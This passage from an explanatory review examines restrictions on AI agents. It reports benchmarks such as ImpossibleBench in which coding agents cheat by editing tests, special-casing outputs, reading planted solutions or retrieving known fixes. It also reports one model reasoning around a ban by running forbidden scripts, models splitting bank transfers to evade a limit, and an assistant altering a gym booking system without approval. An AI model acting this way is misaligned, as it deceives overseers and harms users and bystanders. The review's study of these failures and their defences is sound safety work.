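| Hidden | Success rate fell to near zero | Worse on the original tasks | Almost none that succeeded |

Read-only access to the tests was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them. It couldn't prevent special-casing, because that happens in the agent's own code, which the agent must be able to change. Hiding the tests worked better because every cheating method depends on access to them. Without access to a test that wrongly expects 3, an agent is unlikely to return 3. Few solutions still passed, and most of those seemed to have been written generally enough to accommodate unexpected tests, so their passing is weaker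 evidence of cheating.

Hiding tests also deprives honest agents of information they need. Tests show what a program should do where the written description is unclear, and programmers normally have access to them.

The cheating rate includes only successful attempts, so agents may still be trying to cheat even when it is near zero. Blocking those attempts is enough if the restriction has no gaps, but otherwise an agent that keeps trying may find one.

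### Stricter prompts and a way to stop

A stricter prompt changes what an agent is inclined to do but doesn't remove any of its options. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the short problems with conflicting tests. All four prohibited editing the tests. With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt told them to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to tailor their code to the tests. With that prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. The prompt made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original tasks.

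Prompts had much less effect on the larger SWE-bench tasks. With conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time under a looser prompt and 54% under the strict one, while Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 55% and 50% of the time. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on these tasks far more reliably, but it also interfered more with honest work.

Zhong and colleagues also reduced cheating by letting agents submit a phrase that asked for human help and ended the run. Without this option, an agent that refused to cheat was told that its submission had failed and had to continue. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the added option reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with a relatively small loss of honest performance. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. A designer who removes ways to cheat should therefore make sure that the agent can still report that it cannot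 do the task.

Detecting cheating afterwards was less reliable. Language models that reviewed records of the runs caught 86–89% of cheating on the short problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 described code that contradicted the task as "backward compatibility", and the reviewing model accepted the explanation.

### Cheating by 2026 models

Newer models still cheat on these tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran ImpossibleBench on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cheated on 78–100% of the impossible tasks. The paper does not state the prompt or the level of test access, so the result does not establish that these models cheat more than those from 2025.

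The same four models cheated at most 2% of the time on *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark built from LiveCodeBench problems. Agents can hard-code answers or edit test files on this benchmark, but the problems have honest solutions. Models that can find those solutions gain less by cheating, which may explain much of the difference.

In their main experiment, Roth and colleagues placed the solution and tests for each of 89 command-line tasks in a folder called "admin". Software recorded each time an agent accessed the planted files. The agents had the same access throughout, but the prompt varied from no instruction to an explicit ban on reading the folder.

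| Model | No instruction | General warning against unintended solutions | Explicit ban on reading the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The first column probably overstates deliberate cheating. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it.

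Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case, because designers usually don't know which shortcuts an agent will find. The explicit ban worked much better, but in one run GLM-5.2 still ran scripts from the folder and then reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading them but not running them. An operating system that denied all access to the folder would have prevented both reading and running the scripts.

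Cheating has also made it harder to measure what models can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if runs with cheating are discarded, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. In 2026, agents also went beyond the limits of their test environments.

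### Blocking access to known answers

Many coding benchmarks use bugs that somebody has already fixed, so an agent with internet access can look up the answer. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, which Jain wrote for Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, measured the effect of preventing this. A language model reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro and judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix.

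Jain then removed the project's history and blocked internet access except to an allow list of sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one percentage point.

These figures suggest that Opus 4.8 Max often looked up answers it could have worked out. If 63% of its successes used a known fix, those successes made up about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1%). Yet blocking access to the fixes lowered its score by only 14.1 points. The comparison is rough, because the reviewing model may have made mistakes and the restrictions may also have blocked legitimate research. Still, the restrictions seem to have made the agent solve more tasks itself.

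Making an answer harder to find can reduce cheating even when agents can still reach it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on the word game Wordle and made the solution file harder to find over six levels, from in plain view to encrypted and buried among many folders. The average cheating rate fell at each step. Two of the models always cheated at the easiest level and never at any other. Hiding the answer is a deterrent rather than a restriction, since a more able or persistent agent might still find it.

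Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, studied what agents do when there is no answer to find. Gui gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, with three runs per task. The agents could read files but not change them, and they had no network access. Gui had also removed all later versions from the project history.

Nearly every model still searched for the answer in the project history, online or elsewhere on the computer, but none of these searches succeeded. In two runs that Gui describes in detail, the models eventually gave up and planned a fix from the code they had. The restriction therefore worked, although it did not remove the models' tendency to look for a shortcut. Gui also cites audits in which blocking the network did not stop such attempts, but prompts that named the forbidden sources reduced them.

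Some of these searches may have been innocent. Gui describes prompts that assign the model a role and restrict it to reading, but mentions no rule against looking for an existing fix, which a human programmer would often do. Gui does exclude some ordinary behaviour, such as viewing the full history with a routine command.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Its only flagged action was checking which packages were installed during a task about a faulty build system, which Gui regards as normal engineering. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the earlier problem, but Jain found that the same model, at its maximum setting, frequently looked up fixes. The two studies used different tasks, instructions and tools, and Jain notes that telling models to keep working without stopping increased attempts to cheat. A model's behaviour in one set-up is therefore weak evidence of how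 it will behave in another.

### The same requests with and without tools

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested more directly whether giving a model tools changes how it follows rules. The researchers asked two older open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, to transfer money in a simulated bank. The policy prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to avoid the limit.

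Two models each received the same prompts and policy in three conditions. In the first, the model could only write text. In the second, it had a transfer tool and the simulation let prohibited payments through. In the third, the simulation blocked those payments. The prompts included 50 requests of each of five kinds, including ordinary ones, ambiguous ones and some that required arithmetic, for a total of 2 × 3 × 5 × 50 = 1,500 trials.

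Llama never recommended a violation in text, but with tools it attempted or made prohibited transfers in 63% of ordinary cases, 85% of ambiguous ones and 82% of those that required arithmetic. Mistral committed no violations on ordinary requests but did on 76% of ambiguous ones. In one example, a model refused to transfer $2,000 when it had no tools, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had a tool and no blocking.

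The results support testing agents with the tools they will actually have. They are weaker evidence that tools cause models to break rules, because the text condition counts bad advice while the tool conditions count attempted or completed transfers. The abstract also says that both models complied perfectly in text, but in the results Mistral gave advice that broke the policy in up to 18% of cases of some kinds.

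Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted violations in 82% of the arithmetic cases when the simulation blocked them, and completed violations in 41% when it did not. They conclude that blocking suppressed nearly half of the unsafe intentions. But the 41% comes from the condition without blocking, so blocking cannot explain the difference. The paper also gives the number of arithmetic cases as both 50 and 100. The two models it tested are much less capable than those of 2026. A single banking task designed to provoke errors is also weak evidence of how often agents break rules in ordinary use.

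### Incomplete and faulty restrictions

A restriction can work as intended and still leave other ways to cheat. Restoring the original tests, for example, made editing them useless but could not stop special-casing. In the banking example, a limit on each transfer would have allowed the two payments of $1,000. Closing these gaps may make the agent less useful.

A faulty restriction fails to block something its designer meant to block. Git, the system most programmers use to store versions of their code, can return a project to an earlier version without deleting the later ones. A benchmark designer who resets a project to the day before a bug was fixed may therefore leave the fix in the project's history. The copies of SWE-bench that Jain's team used had this flaw, which the benchmark's maintainers later corrected. Removing the leftover versions hardly hinders an honest agent, because they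 should never have been there.

In Jain's audit, Opus 4.8 Max took fixes from the project history in 9% of runs, which is evidence of a faulty restriction. It found them on the public web in 57% of runs, but the standard set-up did not restrict web access. Neither result shows that an agent got around a working restriction by switching strategies. The workarounds in ImpossibleBench are better evidence of that.

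Leaks matter during training as well as testing. *Maco-RL* (2026), a method for training agents, removes leaked answers and protects the test files, because models had earned rewards by copying code from project histories, build files and spare copies of the software. Gui suspects that models learn to search for answers when they train in environments with such leaks. If so, closing the leaks could also make models less inclined to cheat later. Zhong and colleagues do not identify a cause, but note that models from different companies cheat in different ways, which suggests that model size alone does not explain the cheating.

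Removing known leaks is a form of deny list, so other sources of answers may remain. Jain used an allow list for internet access, but a permitted package site may offer a newer release of the software that contains the fix. The designer still has to check what each permitted site offers.

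## What does an open-ended action space give a general-purpose agent?

An open-ended action space lets an agent do work its designer did not plan for. Designers can remove particular ways to cheat, but most coding agents can still write and run almost any program. Developers keep that ability because users value it and might otherwise switch to a product that has it. How much usefulness a restriction removes depends on what makes the agent useful. That may be its ability to carry out any computation or its ability to change many things in the world, and a designer can limit one without limiting the other.

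### Four ways to act

A language model produces only text, so other software, which developers call a "harness", has to turn that text into action. In the simplest arrangement, the harness offers a fixed set of functions. An email assistant might have one function that fetches the inbox and another that searches it. The model writes the name of a function and its inputs, and the harness runs the function and returns the result to the model.

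An agent can also write a program for the harness to run, type commands into a command line, or operate a graphical screen by receiving screenshots and sending mouse clicks and keystrokes. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026), a survey of agent designs, compares these interfaces.

| Interface | What the agent can express | Main advantage | Main drawback |
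|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed function calls | Calls to functions that a developer supplied | Narrow scope makes them safer | Hard to carry information from one call to the next |
| Written code | Any program in the language | Loops, conditions and stored values | Programs can crash, and running them safely requires isolation |
| Command line | Any command, or a selection chosen for agents | A good selection leaves the model less to read | Somebody has to design and maintain the selection |
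| Graphical screen | Clicks and keystrokes | Works with ordinary programs that offer no functions to other software | Slow, fragile and exposed to malicious instructions on the screen |

These interfaces overlap, since a command can start a program and a program can issue commands. Many agents also use several at once.

Arunkumar and colleagues describe how agents' action spaces have generally expanded from function calls to code and screens, but they also report that many developers now restrict agents in practice. These developers specify the steps of a workflow and the permitted transitions between them, and leave the model to make smaller decisions within each step.

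### How code combines steps

Suppose a user asks an email agent how much one supplier charged last year, and the invoices are PDF attachments. An agent that can only fetch and search the inbox will find the emails, but it can't open the attachments because it has no function for that. Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (September 2025) describes how an agent with a command line could handle such attachments by writing code that downloads a PDF, converts it to text and searches the text. The agent could then add up the amounts with a few more lines of code.

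The developer could add a function that reads PDFs, but the next user may have invoices in spreadsheets, or want the total in another currency. Each added function helps with requests somebody anticipated. A programming language instead lets the agent combine steps, conditions and loops into a new operation when a user first needs it. For the same reason, an allow list that includes "run this code" permits a wide range of actions.

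Code also reduces how much the model has to read. With ordinary function calls, each result goes back to the model before it chooses the next call. If a call returns a table with 10,000 rows and 20 columns, the model reads all 200,000 cells even when it needs only the average of one column. A program can calculate that average and return a single number.

### Anthropic's case for giving Claude a computer

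Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which works through the command line. According to the 2025 guide, its design principle is to give agents a computer so that they can work as people do. Anthropic reports that its staff also use Claude Code for research, video creation and note-taking, and that the company had begun to run almost all of its major agents on the same harness. The coding agent became a general-purpose agent without a new set of functions for each kind of work.

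Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that in late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used only a command line and a text editor to solve 49% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. That was the best result at the time. The paper also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 45.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find answers on the web, when it could use code to filter the output of its own tools.

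The smaller Sonnet 4.6 improved from 33.3% to 46.6% on BrowseComp, according to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* reports an average improvement of 11% across two benchmarks, with 24% fewer input tokens. The 11% is presumably in percentage points, because the relative gains on BrowseComp were much larger, at 36% for Opus and 40% for Sonnet.

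These are Anthropic's claims about its own product. The company has published instructions for reproducing its search scores, but its account of how useful Claude Code is for other work is based on its own experience.

The BrowseComp result is good evidence for the value of computation, but weaker evidence for the value of unrestricted action. A filtering program takes in search results and returns the relevant parts. It could do this in an isolated environment, with no access to the user's files or accounts and no way to send a message. The agent needs a flexible language because web pages differ and nobody can write every filter in advance, but it doesn't need to change anything outside the program.

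Anthropic also argues that limits in a harness become outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the maximum amount of text it could handle, so developers added a step that cleared its working text. Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, so the step became "dead weight". This argument applies to limits that compensate for a model's weakness. A cap on refunds has a different purpose, and a company may want it even more as the agent becomes more capable.

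The same article recommends less open interfaces for some actions. A command line gives the harness "only a command string" for every action, whereas a dedicated function gives it named arguments that it can check before the action runs. Anthropic suggests dedicated functions for actions that need a security boundary, and user confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. It also describes an alternative that filters commands rather than restricting the interface, in which a second copy of Claude reads each command and judges whether it is safe.

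### Does a coding agent need many tools?

Researchers have disagreed about how many tools a coding agent should have. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) traces the dispute to 2024, when SWE-agent's developers compared a plain command line with an interface they had designed for language models. The agent scored 10.7 percentage points higher on SWE-bench with the designed interface. A later agent, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and gives the model only a command line, yet it scores more than 74% on SWE-bench Verified.

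The two results come from different models and different versions of the benchmark, so they don't show that the designed interface never helped. A likely explanation is that newer models can do with plain commands what older ones needed special tools to do. That explanation fits Anthropic's point about outdated limits.

Yang and colleagues then compared three sets of tools in one experiment in July 2026:

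- the agent's usual tools, including separate ones for reading, searching and editing files, and a command line;
- a command line with tools for reading and searching files, but none for editing them;
- a single tool that runs Python code and shell commands.

The experiment used 93 new computation tasks, such as processing a dataset, and 100 tasks from SWE-bench that required changes to existing software. Hidden programs graded the files that the agents produced for the computation tasks. Two agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, attempted every task three times with each of three sets of tools, for a total of 3,474 planned runs.

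The researchers also guarded against the leaks that spoil many coding benchmarks by removing the project history before each software task and adding the grading tests only after the agent had finished.

The table compares the single tool with whichever of the other two sets was cheaper. The cost is an estimate based on how much text the model read and wrote.

| Tasks | Agent | Difference in cost | Difference in success rate |
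|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | −24.6% | 0.0 points |
| Computation | Codex | −6.7% (not significant) | +2.5 points |
| Changes to software | Claude Code | +14.4% (not significant) | −1.7 points |
| Changes to software | Codex | −19.9% | +0.3 points |

Success rates differed by no more than three percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Whether a single tool saved money depended on the task and the agent, but the only cost increase could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Both statistically significant cost differences were savings. The evidence that a single tool sometimes saves money is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it sometimes costs more.

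Yang and colleagues looked for the reasons in records of the runs. With one tool, Claude had to write a script for every edit instead of making a single call to an editing tool. It wrote 39.9% more text on the software tasks, a difference far too large to be chance. Much of the extra text came from long runs that failed. On tasks where Claude usually succeeded with all three sets of tools, the difference fell to 4.1%.

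Codex saved money by combining several lookups in one script. On the software tasks, it made about 17 tool calls per run with the single tool and 23 with its usual set. Its scripts also returned less text for the model to process. Removing the editing tools while keeping the command line made Codex 4.8% more expensive on those tasks than it was with its usual set, so having fewer tools did not by itself save money.

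Codex has no setting that disables its editing tool, so the researchers instructed the model not to use it. The model rarely disobeyed. The researchers logged 4 uses with the single tool and 7 with the command-line set, compared with 344 when editing was allowed. But because the tool remained available, the Codex experiment tested the effect of telling the model not to use it, rather than the effect of removing it.

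### The number of tools and the extent of power

The study compares different ways of doing the same things. With every set of tools, the agent could execute code, and the researchers had switched off the permission prompts and the sandbox, the isolated environment that normally limits a program's access. Without its editing tool, the agent could still change a file with a shell command. The results therefore do not show how well an agent performs when there are fewer things it can do.

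Removing one of an agent's tools does not reduce the set of changes it can cause if the remaining tools, used in some order, can reproduce everything the removed one did. An assistant with 50 functions that each look up a different train timetable cannot change anything, while an agent with one tool that runs any command can change everything its account on the computer has permission to change.

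Yang and colleagues varied T and kept P(T) almost constant. A restriction makes a system safer only if it removes harmful changes from P(T), so the word "restricting" in their title does not refer to the safety method. The experiment does not show that restrictions have no downside or that they achieve nothing, although the title and success rates alone might suggest either conclusion.

To measure how much usefulness an agent loses under a real restriction, an experimenter has to reduce what the agent can bring about, for instance by checking its calls against symbolic rules, confining its programs to a restricted language or limiting its actions on a screen. Jain tested coding agents without open web access, which did reduce what they could bring about, but their scores fell partly because they could no longer look up the answers. The drop in scores is therefore a poor measure of lost usefulness.

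The study matters for safety because some developers will replace dedicated functions with a single code tool if it saves a fifth or a quarter of the cost. The agent may be able to do the same things as before, but the harness then receives a program instead of a request to "refund $40 to this customer". The developer has to enforce any limit on refunds somewhere else, such as in the payment system.

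### The competitive argument

Even if restricted agents are safer, they may not survive in the market. Gwern makes this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* about "tool AIs", which only give people information, and "agent AIs", which act on their own. A navigation app that suggests a route is a tool AI, while a self-driving car is an agent AI. Gwern points out that people want directions only as a means of arriving.

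The economic part of the argument is that a person who has to approve or carry out each action takes up a larger share of the total time as the system gets faster. Suppose a system takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person would save 10% of the time. If the system becomes ten times faster, preparation takes 0.9 minutes and the whole process 1.9, so removing the person would save 53%. Gwern notes that if human oversight accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the firm's speed.

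People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

This is a strong argument against requiring a person's approval at every step, but it applies much less to automatic restrictions. A refund tool can reject any payment above a limit in a tiny fraction of a second, and the agent can work at full speed within that limit. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses mounted before people could understand the fault and step in. An automatic limit on how much the software may buy or sell works as fast as the software does.

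Gwern also gives a more general proof. An agent can always choose not to act, in which case it does whatever a tool AI would do. It can therefore do at least as well as the tool, and better when action helps. More generally, if solution space B contains every option in solution space A, the best option in B is at least as good as the best in A.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best options, and a system may not choose the best one. Gwern's version assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. It also requires the agent's score to match what people want. More options improve the score a perfect optimizer can reach, but if the score is faulty, they can make the outcome worse for the user, as happened when a sorting program returned an empty list.

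Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiments to run. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, and became superhuman after it began playing against itself. But AlphaGo acted only on a simulated board. A designer can let a system choose its training examples or its moves in a simulation without letting it send emails or spend money.

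Developers face the pressure that Gwern describes. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, likewise attributes the move towards agents to business sense and user demand. But the argument is mostly a reason to expect agents to replace systems that only advise. It is less useful for predicting whether an agent with narrow permissions will lose to one with broad permissions when both act on their own.

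### What a rare failure costs

Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some settings, though he argues that "the pressure will always be there". The same fear gives some buyers a reason to pay for restrictions.

Suppose an unrestricted agent saves a company $2 more per task than a restricted one, but can cause a $10 million failure that the restriction would prevent. The extra savings from five million tasks would cover one failure, so the restricted agent is the better purchase if the unrestricted one fails more often than that. If one failure would bankrupt the company, the failure rate would have to be even lower to justify the unrestricted agent, because the company would lose the later savings too.

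The company could not easily test whether the agent is reliable enough. If an agent fails once in n tasks on average, the chance that it completes 3n tasks without a failure is about e⁻³, or 5%. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in five million, the company would need about 15 million successful tests in a row, on tasks that resemble real use. A restriction can make this testing unnecessary if the designer can show that no permitted action causes the failure.

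The calculation favours restriction only for failures that somebody has identified and managed to exclude. It also depends on how much useful work the restriction prevents. If the agent could no longer do half of its work, the company might lose far more than $2 a task, and could reasonably accept the risk or leave the work to people. When the agent drafts text that somebody will read anyway, the worst failure may do so little harm that an open-ended action space is clearly worth it.

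Gwern describes Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as making the opposite forecast, that narrow tool AIs will win out economically despite the benefits of agency. Neither forecast measures what customers buy, and the outcome may well differ between markets.

### Official advice in 2026

Governments have begun to recommend that organisations restrict the agents they use. The main example is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive data or systems.

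The agencies recommend that each agent have only the permissions its task requires and use only tools on an allow list. Organisations should limit an agent's access at first, for example by restricting its functions or running it in a sandbox, and extend that access as they learn how the agent behaves. A person should approve high-impact actions. Until security practices mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

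This advice covers the extent of an agent's permissions as well as the number of its tools. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a company lets an agent write anywhere in the file system so that it can install software updates. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both. If it could write only where updates are installed, it could still have installed the patch but could not have deleted the logs.

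The agencies also recognise two of the theoretical problems with restriction. One is specification gaming; for example, an agent told to keep a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts. The other is that agents may combine tools in sequences nobody anticipated. They add that an incomplete or outdated allow list can give an agent more access than its owner intended. They therefore recommend combining restrictions with monitoring, testing and human review.

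The guidance reflects the judgement of security agencies and does not measure how much harm its restrictions prevent or how much useful work they rule out. Its advice to keep agents away from sensitive tasks suggests that the agencies do not yet trust restrictions to make agents safe for those tasks. A business that followed this advice would give up some of the most valuable uses of a general-purpose agent.

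In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a case that ABC News had reported as an example of the risks in its guidance. Without approval, an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The agency repeated its advice to avoid broad access.

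The user presumably got a place in the class, and the other customer was harmed. Buyers have much less reason to pay for limits that protect strangers than for limits that protect themselves. In such cases, either the gym has to restrict what any customer's agent can change, or the law has to hold someone responsible for the damage.

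## What does constrained decoding guarantee, and what does it cost?

Every action of a language-model agent starts as text that a harness then carries out, so a designer can restrict the agent while the model is still writing. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every continuation that would break a given set of rules about the output's form. The finished output therefore has the required form, but it can still be wrong or harmful, and the rules can make the model's answers worse.

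### Blocking tokens one at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the surrounding software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The rules usually take the form of a grammar, a formal description of which strings are valid. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the general algorithm:

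1. The model gives each possible next token a probability.
2. A parser, which is a program that checks text against the grammar, marks each token that could still lead to a valid output with a 1 and every other token with a 0.
3. The software sets the probability of every token marked 0 to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they again add up to 1, and draws the next token.

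Let p(t | s) be the model's probability of token t after the text s, and let m(t | s) be the parser's mark. The software then draws from

q(t | s) = p(t | s) × m(t | s) / Σᵥ [p(v | s) × m(v | s)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose a form accepts only "Yes" or "No", and the model gives "Yes" 0.5, "Sure" 0.3 and "No" 0.2. The mask removes "Sure" and leaves a total of 0.7, so "Yes" rises to about 0.71 and "No" to about 0.29.

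A grammar is an allow list, but a few rules can describe infinitely many valid outputs, so people don't have to list them individually. A malicious prompt can change the model's probabilities, but it can't get the model to output a token the grammar forbids, as long as the attacker can't alter the grammar.

A model's tokens don't line up with the units of a grammar, which complicates the parser's job. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, give the example of a grammar with two kinds of word, an "a" followed by b's and an "a" followed by c's. The token "aba" contains one whole word and the start of another, so the parser has to track both ways the second word could end. Their tool builds a lookup table of such cases in advance and then takes 5–32 milliseconds per token. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that handling the mismatch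 poorly can significantly lower accuracy.

Park and colleagues also found bugs in existing tools, some of which blocked valid tokens. Blocking valid tokens makes the system less useful, while letting an invalid token through would break the guarantee. The designer also needs access to the model's token probabilities, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out. A customer who receives only finished text must rely on the provider to apply the grammar.

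### How masking distorts the model's choices

The parser checks whether a valid ending exists, but not how likely the model is to write one. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, while all of those after B are. Both can lead to a valid output, so the mask blocks neither, and the model still starts with A 90% of the time.

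Suppose the designer lets the model write freely 1,000 times and keeps only the valid outputs. About 900 outputs start with A, of which 9 are valid, and 100 start with B, all of them valid. A's true share of the valid outputs is therefore 0.009/0.109, or about 8%. In general, this method gives each valid output y the probability p(y) divided by the total probability of all valid outputs. The method is slow because the model needs about nine attempts for each valid output in this example, and it would need far more if valid outputs were rarer.

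Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, derive the exact correction, which is to multiply each token's masked probability by the chance that the model, writing freely after that token, would end with a valid output, and then rescale. This gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for B, and rescaling restores the 8% and 92% shares.

Calculating the exact chance that a partial output will end up valid would mean considering every possible ending, so a tool called SHIM estimates it. Its developers let the model write 1,000 outputs freely for each grammar, recorded the parser's state at every token, and trained a small model to predict from that state whether the finished output would be valid. On formulas and database queries, SHIM's distribution was four to five times closer to the correct one than masking's, measured by KL divergence, and SHIM took at most 1.25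 times as long.

Every finished output is still valid despite the distortion, but the distortion affects which valid output the agent produces, and this can matter for safety. If the grammar allows only payment orders, a model that would have written "this invoice looks fraudulent" has to write a payment order instead. The designer can prevent this by making a refusal or a request for help a valid output. In ImpossibleBench, a similar option greatly reduced cheating by some models.

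### Grammars that exclude good answers

A parser may also reject outputs that it should accept. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested a tool that checks TypeScript programs as a model writes them. The tool did not support some ordinary features, such as references to things defined later in the program. When a model was about to use one of these features, the tool blocked it, and the model continued with text to which it had assigned low probability, sometimes never finishing the program.

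Each run had a limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens. On one set of short programming problems, the model Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% without the tool and 72.3% with it. Even apart from the runs that reached a limit, 0.69% of the constrained programs were invalid, so the guarantee did not always hold in practice.

Biagiola and colleagues then varied how much of a language's syntax the parser accepted. With a complete parser, constrained decoding raised the share of correct programs by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion, presumably because smaller models make more syntax errors when unconstrained. Incomplete parsers reduced the share by up to 97%.

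A designer who uses a grammar for safety excludes some working programs on purpose, so a similar loss is likely if the model would often have written them. Training the model on programs that the tool accepts may reduce the loss. In the TypeScript experiments, 53–73% fewer runs exceeded the time limit after such training.

### No room for reasoning

A grammar that admits only final answers can prevent a model from working them out. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. Proposition 3.1 assumes that the model has a fixed number of layers, that its arithmetic precision grows only logarithmically with input length, and that the grammar admits finitely many outputs. Under these assumptions, for every input length n, some circuit of threshold gates produces the same output as the constrained model. A threshold gate switches on when enough of its inputs are on.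 The circuit can get wider as n grows, but its depth, the number of gates a signal passes through in sequence, stays constant.

A grammar that allows only a finite set of outputs limits how many sequential calculations the model can do while answering. The set has a longest output, and the model does a fixed number of sequential calculations per token because it has a fixed number of layers. If the grammar allows only "yes" and "no", the model must answer in a single token, however large the problem is.

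One example problem is deciding whether a driver can get from one town to another through a network of one-way streets. Circuits of constant depth can't solve this for networks of every size unless two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NL, are the same, which most experts doubt. A model that can write down intermediate steps can follow the streets one by one. Banerjee and colleagues draw on an earlier result that for any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, some language model can simulate each step with one token.

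The proposition limits what models of this kind can do across inputs of every size, so it does not predict how many questions of a given size a particular model will get wrong. Whether it extends to grammars with infinitely many outputs is an open question. The limit comes from the missing steps, not the mask, so a model that follows an instruction to immediately answer "yes" or "no" has the same limit without constrained decoding.

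CRANE, the method the paper is named after, restores the missing reasoning steps by constraining only the answer. The prompt tells the model to put its answer between two markers. The grammar applies from when the model produces the opening marker until it produces the closing one, and the model writes freely before and after.

Banerjee and colleagues tested CRANE on two tasks. In GSM-Symbolic, nine models had to answer mathematical word problems with a formula, because the problems contained variables in place of numbers. In FOLIO, three models translated 203 sets of English statements into formal logic. Averaging the published results over the models gives these shares of correct answers:

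| Method | GSM-Symbolic | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint, no request to reason | 27.0% | Not tested |
| Constraint from the start | 28.3% | 35.0% |
| Free reasoning, no constraint | 31.6% | 29.2% |
| CRANE | 36.7% | 39.9% |

Comparing the first two rows suggests that the constraint itself did no harm on GSM-Symbolic. The models did worse than in the third row because they did not reason first. On FOLIO, where the grammar let models reason in comments, constraining the output from the start worked better than free reasoning without any constraint.

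On GSM-Symbolic, 88% to 100% of CRANE's formulas had correct syntax, depending on the model. Output can be invalid because the grammar has no effect until the model writes the opening marker, and a run can reach its length limit before the closing one. A harness that executes only complete text between the markers would take no action in such cases, which is a safe failure for most tasks.

### Does the constraint or the prompt do the harm?

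*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have often blamed masking for effects caused by a different prompt. Researchers who compare free-text answers with answers in JSON, a standard format for structured data, usually change the prompt as well as the decoding.

They prove that masking can't lower accuracy if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same and the grammar permits the correct answer. Let Zₜ be the share of the probability that the mask leaves in place at step t of the correct answer Y, which has T tokens. Then

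P(Y with masking) = P(Y without masking) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

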